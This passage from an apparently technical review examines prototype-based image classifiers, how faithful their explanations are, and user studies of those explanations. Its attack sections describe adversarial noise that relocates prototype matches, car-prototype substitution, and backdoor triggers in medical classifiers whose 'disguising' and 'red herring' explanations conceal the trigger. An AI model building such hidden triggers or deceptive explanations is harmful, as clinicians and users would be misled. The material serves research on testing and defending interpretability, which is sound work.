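The statistical check in the paper is weak. The paper compares importances from the training and test photographs with a Welch t-test and treats very small p-values as confirmation that they do not differ, when small p-values normally indicate a difference. Even a correct test would compare only averages over all prototypes, so it could miss large changes in individual ones. A builder can check stability more directly by computing the importances on two sets of photographs and correlating them prototype by prototype.

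The logarithm in ProtoPNet's score also makes importances hard to compare between matches. An alteration that adds 0.01 to the squared distance lowers the woodpecker's head score of 6.499 by about 2 points, but the sparrow's score of 1.447 by only about 0.02. Importances are therefore best used to rank features within one match. They do not show which colour or texture matters, and the alterations can overlap. For example, smoothing the plumage may also blur its outline.

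### Several patches for one prototype

If five matching patches are all the same blue but differ in shape, a reader can infer that the blue matters. *This Looks Like Those* builds a network, ProtoConcepts, around this idea. ProtoPNet could also display its five nearest patches, but after projection only one of them would be the prototype, and the others would be at different distances from it. In ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in latent space with centre $c$ and a size $r$, and every patch inside the ball gets the same score:

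$$s = \min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the patch to $c$. The paper calls $r$ the radius, but in this formula the ball contains every patch whose squared distance is at most $r$.

Suppose $r$ is 0.3 and three training patches lie at squared distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 from the prototype. ProtoPNet's formula would score them 3.04, 2.40 and 1.79. With the cap, all three score 1.47, so each is an equally accurate picture of the prototype. A patch outside the ball, at 0.9, scores 0.75 with or without the cap. But if two cells of a photograph both fall inside the ball, they tie for the highest score, and a single box would mark only one of them.

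Training changes in four ways so that each ball contains several patches that belong together:

1. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls only the closest prototype of the right class towards each photograph. ProtoConcepts sums the distances for the $k$ closest prototypes, so more prototypes gather patches.
2. A penalty on $r^2$ keeps the balls small, since a large ball could contain patches with little in common.
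3. The score is flat inside a ball, which would leave gradient descent nothing to follow. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient there.
4. Projection disappears. After training, the network discards balls that contain no training patch and adjusts the final layer.

On birds, the modified versions of ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.2 points higher than the originals. The starting size of the balls matters more. In a ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting value of 4 left only 61 balls with patches in them, and accuracy after discarding the rest was 81.5%. At 4.5, 188 balls remained and accuracy was 85.2%. At 5, all 202 remained and accuracy was 85.0%. Someone has to look at the patches to tell when the balls have become too large, because this can't be determined from accuracy.

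In the paper's hummingbird example, ProtoPNet matches the red throat of a male ruby-throated hummingbird to a prototype with a red throat, so a reader would assume that the red matters. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype includes some patches with red throats and some with grey, which suggests that it represents the grey head and the change to a white breast. But the two networks were trained separately, so the second can't show what the first responded to.

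The new cluster cost may have caused the difference. In this version $k$ is 10, so the cost is low only if every photograph of a species has a patch close to each of that species' ten prototypes. A prototype for red throats would be penalised on every photograph of a female, whose throat is not red.

### A separate branch for colour

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from the other features inside the network. One branch receives a greyscale copy of the photograph and can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives the photograph reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, one for each cell of the latent grid, and processes each pixel separately, so it can use colour but not shape.

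For each part of each species, the shape and colour branches each give every cell a resemblance between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the two values at each cell, takes the highest product as the score for that part, and averages the part scores to get the species' total. A head with a shape resemblance of 0.9 and a colour resemblance of 0.2 scores 0.18, and a reader can see from the two values that the colour was a poor match.

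Both numbers in the display have to come from the same cell. If the head cell has 0.9 for shape and 0.2 for colour, and a cell on a flower has 0.2 and 0.9, the highest product is still 0.18. Printing the highest value from each branch would show 0.9 for both, suggesting that the bird matches well in shape and colour.

Training adds two terms to the usual classification loss. The first trains the greyscale branch to classify well on its own, so that it uses as much shape and texture as it can. The second aligns the prototypes with parts of the bird, which a separate network, PDiscoNet, has already learned to identify from species labels alone. The first prototype of every species might then be a head and the second a belly, so a reader can compare two species part by part. For each prototype, the display shows five greyscale patches, a bar of typical colours and five colour patches.

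The table compares LucidPPN with its own greyscale branch and with PIP-Net, which does not separate the features.

| Dataset | PIP-Net | Greyscale branch | Both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.3% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Cars | 88.2% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Dogs | 80.8% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

Colour adds nothing for cars, as expected, because the same model comes in many colours. On birds it adds 1.4 points. Training pushes the greyscale branch to classify as well as it can alone, and the gain measures only what colour adds beyond that, so it could be small even if colour is useful for telling birds apart.

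Pach and colleagues also changed the hues of the bird photographs but not their brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The greyscale branch stayed at 80.3%, as expected from its design, because its input hardly changes.

The separation is incomplete. Shape and texture remain mixed, as the researchers acknowledge, and brightness reaches both branches. Pure red and a medium green can turn into the same grey, but a black head and a white head still look different in greyscale, so part of what a reader would call colour counts as shape and texture. Reducing the photograph also blends stripes narrower than a cell into one colour, so a finely striped yellow and black patch may reach the colour branch as olive.

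### Names with pictures attached

Concept bottleneck models instead predict named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. They learn the concepts from labelled examples, but a network may detect "has stripes" from a background that usually accompanies striped animals. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, attach pictures to the names so that a user can check them.

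A segmentation model first cuts the image into parts and blacks out everything around each one. The network compares each part with its prototypes, and softmax turns the similarities into shares. Each prototype has a table row with its picture and concepts. In a model trained on celebrity portraits, for instance, one row pairs a picture of hair with "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". A user can scan the table for rows where the words do not fit the picture.

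The network decodes each prototype into an image, encodes that image again and computes only with the result, so a prototype can't contain information that its image lacks. Halfway through training, the network also replaces each of these images with the closest part of a real image, which it keeps from then on.

Colamonaco and colleagues define a concept by its pictures, so a part is "red" if and only if it looks like one of the prototypes marked red. The network doesn't follow this definition strictly, because it averages the prototypes' concept probabilities, weighted by their shares. Suppose a part has a 60% share for a prototype whose probability of being red is 0.3 and a 40% share for one whose probability is 0.9. The average is 0.54, so the network classifies the part as red although the closest prototype is not marked red. The calculation reliably matches the definition only when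 one prototype has nearly the whole share, so the display should include the shares.

On portraits, the model predicted concepts with 78.5% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without the concept, while a standard concept bottleneck model reached 81.3%. On birds, the two were nearly equal, at 90.0% and 89.9%. But the bird experiment did not test the pictures of parts, because it treated the whole photograph as one part and the network reconstructed another encoder's outputs instead of images. The evidence that users can read the pictures comes from portraits, coloured digits and simple rendered objects.

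The table also leaves some of the original ambiguity. If a picture of a red cube is labelled "red" and "cube", the reader still can't tell which pixels led the network to either word. Comparing several rows that share a word helps, for the same reason that comparing several patches helps in ProtoConcepts.

### Captions from a separate model

A quicker way to get a description in words is to use a vision-language model to caption each prototype patch. The caption may describe the patch perfectly and still be wrong about what the network responds to, because the captioning model receives only the picture. If two networks shared a patch but responded to different features in it, the caption would be the same for both. For the prototype with the red eye, the caption would very likely be "red eye", although the network responds to the stripes.

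Like other post-hoc explanations, such a caption takes no part in the computation. A builder can test it as a hypothesis by changing the eye's colour and measuring how the score changes. In some fields a good caption may be impossible to write, because a distinctive patch of breast tissue on a mammogram, for example, may have no name.

A vision-language model could instead supply the concept labels for training, as Colamonaco and colleagues suggest. Those labels would then take part in the prediction, but the network would also learn the labelling model's mistakes.

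### One woodpecker's head in nine displays

Suppose the head prototype of the red-bellied woodpecker responds to the sharp border between the cap and the pale cheek, and the cap's red colour makes no difference. The table shows how each display could mislead a reader about a network that relies on this border. ProtoConcepts, LucidPPN, the tree and the concept model each require training a new network, which might learn to rely on a different feature. The importance scores and captions can be added to an existing network.

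| Display | What the reader sees | What the reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring sheet | Two heads, a heatmap and a similarity score of 6.499 | The score is high because of the red cap. |
| Decoded image | A blurred bird with a reddish head | Details lost in the blur, such as the border, do not matter. |
| Complete training photograph | A woodpecker on a trunk | The whole bird matched, or the trunk did. |
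| Path through a tree | "Head: present", then further nodes | The network recognised a woodpecker at this node, when it only separated two groups of species. |
| Importance in words | "Shape: high. Hue: low." | The length of the bill matters, or colour is irrelevant to the whole prediction. |
| Several patches | Five heads, all with red caps | Red is what the patches have in common. |
| Separate colour branch | Grey heads with a high resemblance, and a red bar | The outline of the head matched, when the contrast between cap and cheek did. |
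| Named concept | A head labelled "red crown" | The network detects the crown by its redness. |
| Caption | "Red-capped head with a long bill" | The network used both the cap and the bill. |

Most of these mistakes persist because every example has a red cap. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* checked its results by looking at other species that scored high on the same prototype. A display can include such a case, such as a black-capped head with the same border and a high score, to show the reader that the red is unnecessary. Adding a red head that lacks the border and scores low would show that red is not enough.

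## Testing whether the matches explain the prediction

A user who trusts a prototype explanation relies on an argument with three steps:

1. The prediction depends on the image only through its similarity scores.
2. Each score measures how closely part of the image resembles an example that the user can see.
3. Therefore, the examples on display explain the prediction.

Step 1 holds by design. ProtoPNet's final layer receives only the 2,000 scores, so two photographs with the same scores always get the same label. Step 2 is less certain, because the training uses no human judgements of likeness. Chen and colleagues intended the cluster and separation costs to give the latent space a meaningful structure, but both use only the species labels. They favour any feature that keeps species apart, whether or not a person can see it. Step 3 may be false even if the first two are true, because the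 user sees only a few matches and the prediction depends on all of them.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, made step 2 testable by requiring that a ProtoPNet score two image patches as similar if and only if a person finds them similar. They argue that pointing out a similarity helps a user only if the user finds the two things similar for the same reasons. Otherwise the user would have to interpret the latent vectors, which come from an ordinary deep network. They tested both directions of the requirement on CUB-200-2011, with ProtoPNets built on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19.

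### A head prototype on a bird's stomach

The first experiment started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. It then added a faint pattern of noise, computed to lower the prototype's score there and raise it somewhere else. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the head. The network still classified the altered photographs in the examples correctly, so a user would have seen the right species with an absurd explanation.

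Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often such noise works on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. They counted a success if at least one of the five then scored higher elsewhere than at its original match. The noise succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, since only one prototype has to move and its new match may be in a neighbouring cell on the same head. The high rates still show that invisible details can control where a prototype matches. This problem is separate from misplaced crops, because the highest score moves to another cell.

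Like the altered backgrounds of Sacha and colleagues, this noise is computed to disrupt the matching. The result shows that a match can score high without a visible likeness, but not how often this happens with unaltered photographs.

### Compression as a hidden clue

The second experiment used a more ordinary change, JPEG compression, which reduces the size of an image file and leaves small artefacts that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed their training photographs heavily and left the others alone. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals.

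| Encoder | Accuracy, same species compressed | Accuracy, original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the compressed species. If the two halves have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by roughly 71 points with ResNet-18. All three networks also did better on the compressed test than ProtoPNets trained on normal photographs, which reached 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%. This would be expected if the artefacts helped the three networks rule out half of the species.

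The explanations did not show that compression artefacts affected the scores. On a compressed photograph, the best-matching prototype matched a plausible part of the bird with a high score. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the photograph with the original, which looks almost the same, the score dropped sharply. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the artefacts did more than raise every score by the same proportion. The evidence about scores comes from selected examples, but the accuracy figures cover the whole test set and support the same conclusion.

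A network may sometimes be right to separate patches that look alike to most people. An expert can distinguish two sparrows that a beginner can't, and a useful bird classifier should too. Requiring the network's similarity scores to match human judgement is therefore too strict as a general rule. The compression result is still a fault, because the artefacts have nothing to do with the species. Something similar could happen in medicine if one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease and stored its files differently. A match between two lesions would look sensible to a radiologist, but the score would depend partly on the file format.

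### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They trained ProtoViT, the transformer network that splits each prototype into smaller pieces, to recognise the 200 species in CUB-200-2011. They then replaced every prototype with its closest match from a different set of images and adjusted the network to the new prototypes. One set contained 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB-200-2011, and the other was Stanford Cars.

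The table shows accuracy on bird photographs, averaged over five runs, for three encoders.

| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, a network that explains its bird predictions with car prototypes loses only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek also compare its 85.7% accuracy with the 85.8% in the original ProtoViT paper, which makes the loss look smaller than in their own experiment. In one explanation, a least auklet's eye matches a car's headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes match black wings with black car doors, or blue plumage with blue paintwork.

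The final layer evidently uses the prototypes more as reference points than as likenesses of bird parts. On a map, the distances to any three landmarks not on one line determine a position, whatever the landmarks are. Similarity scores to 2,000 car parts may likewise contain nearly all the information about a bird's latent vectors that the classifier needs. The replacements were also the car patches closest to the original prototypes, so many of the scores may have changed little.

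A user would notice a car among the prototypes for a bird. Prototypes from unfamiliar bird species are harder to spot, especially as small patches, but a builder can detect both substitutions by checking that every prototype comes from a training photograph of its own class. The attack also requires access to the model. It shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the matches make visual sense, but it provides little evidence about how often an honestly trained ProtoViT shows misleading matches. Carretero and colleagues also found, without an attack, that removing two mechanisms from OPAL left its accuracy intact but made its prototypes much less consistent and stable.

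### Hidden triggers in medical images

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network so that a small mark in the image, called a trigger, changes the label the network predicts. Baniecki and Biecek planted backdoors in PIP-Nets for two tasks, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones and abnormal bone X-rays from normal ones. The trigger was one of four small patches, placed in a random corner of the image.

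They tried two kinds of attack. A disguising attack changes the label but keeps the explanation close to the original. A red herring attack also changes the explanation, so that it appears to support the new label. The table gives the range across three encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T).

| Attack | Images | Loss of accuracy without the trigger (points) | Labels changed by the trigger |
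|---|---|---|---|
| Disguising | Skin lesions | 0.1 to 4.8 | 82% to 91% |
| Disguising | Bone X-rays | 2.4 to 5.3 | 75% to 84% |
| Red herring | Skin lesions | 0 to 1.2 | 89% to 97% |
| Red herring | Bone X-rays | 0.4 to 6.4 | 78% to 96% |

The last column counts changed labels, whether or not the explanation concealed the trigger, so it doesn't measure how often a user would be deceived. In Baniecki and Biecek's successful examples, the explanation highlights plausible areas of skin or bone, but they also show failures in which it highlights the trigger.

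PIP-Net's label can change only if at least one presence score changes. In one disguised example, one additional prototype was enough to change the label, and it looked plausible. The displayed arithmetic was therefore correct, but the visible patch did not cause the high score. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand would not have exposed the backdoor either, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers.

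### Which objections the replies answer

Data augmentation is the most direct way to address the problem shown by the compression experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues retrained their networks with a 50% chance of compressing each training image, whatever its species. After retraining, accuracy was 74.6% to 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% to 77.7% on the original photographs. The scores of the top prototypes varied much less between versions, though some differences remained. Augmentation works here because compression no longer predicts the species, but a builder can apply it only to a clue that someone has already thought of.

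Adversarial training counters the deliberate noise by adding altered images to the training data. It reduced the noise's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. It also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%, which few builders would accept. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also found that adversarial training made prototype explanations more stable, in a ProtoPNet for birdsong tested with attacks that pushed a recording's latent representation towards a randomly chosen prototype.

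PIP-Net's alignment loss addresses a different part of the objection by encouraging the network to treat patches that look alike to a person as alike, at least for the alterations used in training. Patches that look different can still share a prototype, as the clip-art suns and dogs could. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that mix distinct concepts, such as throats and heads of different colours. The car substitution in its present form does not work on PIP-Net. As *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains, PIP-Net has no projection step, so it stores no patches that an attacker could replace. But the backdoors did work on PIP-Net, and Baniecki and Biecek used a modified version of its alignment loss to hide the triggers.

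PIP-Net's ability to abstain did not work as a safeguard in their experiments. Their medical models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar inputs, although Nauta and colleagues had reported low acceptance rates for unrelated images.

Defenders of prototype networks can correctly point out that ordinary networks are just as easy to fool. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) found that, judged by accuracy alone, a prototype network for reading ballots was as vulnerable as ordinary networks. This answers the claim that a prototype layer makes a classifier less secure. It doesn't support step 2, because ordinary networks aren't presented as showing users their internal similarities, and because in the stomach experiment the explanation failed even though the label was right.

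### When the matches settle the class

Even if every score measured a visible likeness, a short list of matches might not explain the prediction. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask for a stronger kind of explanation, called an abductive latent explanation, which is a set of facts about an image's latent representation that guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining facts are.

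The simplest version lists the highest prototype scores in order. The reader then knows the exact scores of the listed prototypes and that every other score lies between zero and the lowest listed score. The list is sufficient if no combination of unlisted scores in that range would change the predicted class.

Checking every combination is unnecessary because the class totals are weighted sums. Let $c$ be the predicted class, $k$ a rival, $E$ the set of listed prototypes, $s_j$ their scores and $m$ the lowest of them. The smallest possible lead of $c$ over $k$ is

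$$\sum_{j\in E}(w_{cj}-w_{kj})\,s_j \;+\; m\sum_{j\notin E}\min(0,\;w_{cj}-w_{kj})$$

For each rival class, the test assigns an unlisted prototype its highest possible value if it favours the rival and zero if it favours the predicted class. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the listed prototypes are enough to determine the prediction.

Suppose a network distinguishes clay-coloured sparrows from Brewer's sparrows with a head and a wing prototype for each. Every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. A photograph gets these scores:

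| Prototype | Score |
|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 4 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 3 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 2 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 1 |

The totals are 6 and 4, so the network predicts a clay-coloured sparrow. The next table shows what a reader can conclude from a partial list.

| Listed matches | Lowest possible total, clay-coloured | Highest possible total, Brewer's | Class settled? |
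|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 4 | 8 | No |
| Top two | 4 | 6 | No |
| Top three | 6 | 5 | Yes |

The top two matches don't determine the class, because another photograph could share them and get the other label. If the two heads again scored 4 and 3, but the clay-coloured wing scored 0.5 and the Brewer's wing 2.5, the totals would be 4.5 and 5.5. The network would call the bird a Brewer's sparrow, yet "It is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like this head" would still fit the photograph. Listing the third match rules out such a photograph, since the Brewer's wing can then score at most 2.

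With ten prototypes per class, the gap can be much larger. Suppose the woodpecker's head and wing, at 6.499 and 4.392, are the two highest scores in its photograph. They guarantee the woodpecker 10.9 points, but a rival species with ten scores just below 4.392 could reach almost 44. Ten matches can still be enough to settle the prediction, because no rival can overtake the predicted species if it has all ten of the highest scores and the weights are equal. Similar species make this less likely, because their prototypes also score high and take some of the top ten places.

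### How many matches it takes

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, initially with ten prototypes per class. They then extended each list of prototypes until it was enough to determine the class. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed. Oxford Pets contains photographs of cats and dogs, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
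|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

A list of 217 matches for one bird is too long for a person to use. The researchers conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, with about ten prototypes, are misleading, but averages alone can't show this. On Stanford Cars, where correct predictions needed 12.3 matches on average, ten may be enough for many photographs. An insufficient list also isn't false unless someone presents it as complete. The test allows every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no real photograph could produce, so it may require more matches than necessary.

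A second method uses the triangle inequality to limit many unreported distances from one reported distance. If a latent patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the other prototype. The method lists patch-prototype pairs, then removes pairs until every remaining one is necessary.

For correctly classified birds, the geometric explanation needed an average of 671 pairs out of 98,000. The 217 scores in the simple list correspond to 10,632 pairs, because each score is the highest of 49 cells. The geometric explanation is therefore much shorter by this measure, but still too long to read. For wrongly classified birds, it needed all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that a builder could treat an unusually large set of pairs as a warning that the prediction is doubtful.

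A scoring sheet with exact subtotals and every rival class's total can establish the predicted class in far fewer lines. But the subtotals have no pictures beside them, so readers can check the sum while most of it remains unexplained. Sufficiency also does not fix step 2, because a sufficient set can include a head prototype that matches a stomach.

### Other similarity measures

The first version of the geometric method worked only with ordinary distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extended it to networks that use angles, shares or Gaussian prototypes, which have a spread as well as a centre. The paper also applied the simple list to all of these networks. The table shows the average number of prototypes the simple list needed, for correct and wrong predictions together.

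| Network | CUB-200-2011 | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| Gaussian prototypes | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

The figure of 16 is calculated from a reported share of 4.4%, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds. The numbers also vary widely between photographs. PIP-Net's average of 18 on birds has a standard deviation of 38, so a few photographs must have very long lists while most have fewer than 18.

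Because PIP-Net's weights are sparse, the method can also start by listing every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. It then adds prototypes only as needed to rule out other classes. This reduced the average list length to 103 on flowers and 30 on pets. The researchers conclude that networks with few, non-negative weights are easier to explain with a guarantee. The results partly support this, but no design has the shortest lists on every dataset, and even 18 matches are more than most users would read. The researchers did not test removing redundant prototypes after training, which would shorten the lists further.

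### Whole-input prototypes

Most of this evidence concerns patches. Hoffmann and colleagues say their objection also covers the digit network of Li and colleagues, but they tested only ProtoPNet. The objection should apply to whole-input networks, because they also compare encoder outputs. Faint noise might move the code of a 4 close to a prototype of a 9, and the network might also use compression as a clue. But a whole-input match has no location, so it can't move from a head to a stomach.

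*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes autoencoder networks as highly interpretable because of their decoders. A builder could also use the decoder to redraw the new input from its code. If a 4 came back as a 9, the encoder would have misrepresented it. This check would probably miss compression artefacts, which a decoder may blur away even if they affect the code. None of the experiments above tested this.

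The car substitution might be harder with KMEx, which has no final weights to adjust after the prototypes change. For almost every image, the nearest new prototype would have to belong to the same class as the nearest old one. This too is an inference from the design, since Baniecki and Biecek attacked only patch networks.

The CIFAR models of Soria and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about sufficiency. Their latent grid had a single cell, so each prototype was in effect a whole-input prototype, although the researchers don't describe it that way. The simple lists still needed 37 of 100 prototypes for correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and 868 of 1,000 on CIFAR-100. The geometric method reduced these to 7 and 277. Comparing whole images therefore doesn't make a short list sufficient when the final layer adds up many scores.

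In KMEx, by contrast, one match is enough to explain the prediction if the user also knows that no other prototype is closer. In the digit network, the closest match is not guaranteed to be enough, because distant prototypes also influence the prediction.

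## Testing the explanations on people

A list of matches that guarantees the prediction is of little use if people can't understand it. Several groups have therefore tested prototype explanations on people, mostly paid online workers. Their studies address four questions, and a network can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a network calls a Brewer's sparrow a clay-coloured sparrow.

| Question | Task for the user |
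|---|---|
| Likeness: do the matched patches look alike? | Compare the sparrow's head with the head in the prototype |
| Error detection: can the user tell right predictions from wrong ones? | Accept or reject "clay-coloured sparrow" |
| Forecasting: can the user predict the network's output? | Work out from the matches which species the network chose |
| Preference: does the user want the explanation? | Choose between this network and one without explanations |

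The two heads may look very alike because the species do. A user may forecast the network's answer by adding up the scores, and like the display, but still accept the wrong species. Detecting errors matters most to someone who acts on single predictions, such as a radiologist, while forecasting matters more to someone who wants to understand the network before anyone relies on it.

### Spotting wrong predictions

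In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people, 50 in each, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heatmaps: GradCAM, which explains an ordinary network after training, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. They hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations instead of knowledge of birds.

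After pilot studies, the researchers also simplified the displays heavily. They cut ProtoPNet's scoring sheet to little more than the pairs of matched patches. Their ProtoTree had 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps per bird, which overwhelmed the pilot participants. The results therefore don't show how the full versions would perform, which could be better or worse. Even with the simplified display, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the GradCAM studies.

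In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The table shows how often they accepted right and wrong predictions for birds.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
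| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. The best measure of error detection is how much more often participants accepted right predictions than wrong ones, because someone who accepted everything would be correct on all the right predictions and catch no errors. By this measure, ProtoPNet helped somewhat and ProtoTree hardly at all. ProtoPNet's lead over GradCAM may be due to chance, given how much individuals varied.

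In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for one photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network was right, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

These figures are weaker evidence that people can detect errors than they seem. A participant who always picked the explanation with the strongest matches would tend to succeed when the network was right and fail when it was wrong. With GradCAM, success fell from 71.2% when the network was right to 26.4% when it was wrong, almost exactly the rate of guessing. The researchers did not test the prototype networks on cases where the network was wrong, so ProtoPNet's 54.5% may mostly reflect people's ability to identify the class the network predicted.

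ProtoTree's distinction task also worked differently. Participants followed the path to the last two nodes, then decided for themselves whether each prototype was present, which led them to one of four classes. If they did equally well at both nodes, an overall accuracy of 33.8% means they chose the correct branch about 58% of the time at each.

Kim and colleagues tried two versions of the agreement task for ProtoTree. Participants scored 53.6% when they rated the similarity of each match and 52.8% when they marked the first step they disagreed with. Neither result differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance, and the spread between participants makes a true average above about 58% unlikely. The same people answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so they understood how a decision tree works and probably had trouble judging the matches.

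### Judging whether the patches look alike

The similarity ratings support this explanation. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in the distinction study and −0.52 in the agreement study. A negative value apparently indicates agreement here, probably because rank 1 is the best match. Neither value is statistically significant, which they take as a sign of a gap between human and network judgement. But the reported p-values correspond to a sample of about ten, too small for even a correlation of 0.6 to be significant. The evidence against ProtoPNet's scores is therefore weaker than the evidence against ProtoTree's.

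Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the HIVE studies because people use rating scales differently, rectangles can cover far more than the actual match, and HIVE hid the scores that the networks rely on. HIVE also tested only two prototype networks, both on birds.

Their own participants, also from Mechanical Turk, chose between two options instead of giving ratings. An outline marked the area where a prototype's activation exceeded 70%. The researchers tested six prototype networks, all with the same ResNet-18 encoder, and ACE, which groups image segments into concepts but does not classify. The images showed birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves.

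In one experiment, participants chose the clearer of two prototypes. In another, they chose which of two matches had patches that were more alike. The researchers then repeated the experiments with "both" and "none" as additional answers. The table gives the percentage of times that participants chose each method, alone or as part of "both".

| Method | Clearer prototype | Clear prototype, with "both" and "none" | More similar match | Similar match, with "both" and "none" |
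|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3% | 95.2% | 71.9% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 63.6% | 89.6% | 51.9% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 47.4% | 61.1% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| SPARROW | 38.7% | 51.8% | 43.9% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0% | 60.3% | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 37.6% | 53.3% | 22.6% | 30.6% |

In the comparison of 1,156 pairs of matches, participants chose TesNet's match 71.88% of the time, which shows only that its matches looked better than its rivals' on average. Against ProtoPNet alone, they chose TesNet's match 49.6% of the time. Participants found 95% of TesNet's prototypes clear, but when they could reject both options, they approved only 43% of its matches, so a clear prototype can evidently match something that people don't find similar.

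The approval rates may be slightly too low, because the request for the closer pair still came before the option "both" in the instructions. But participants answered "none" more often than "both" whichever two methods they compared. The experiment also used the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction, so weak or irrelevant matches can't explain the low approval.

Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one per class, reached about 88% accuracy on the cats and dogs even though its matches looked very dissimilar. A patch only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, so a correct classification doesn't require a close match.

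Studies by a network's own developers can give a different ranking. Rymarczyk and colleagues asked 40 workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how salient each prototype's highlighted feature was. Across 2,400 answers, ProtoPool averaged 3.66, compared with 2.87 for ProtoTree and 2.85 for ProtoPool without focal similarity. Focal similarity barely changed accuracy on birds (85.5% with it, 85.3% without), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement in salience.

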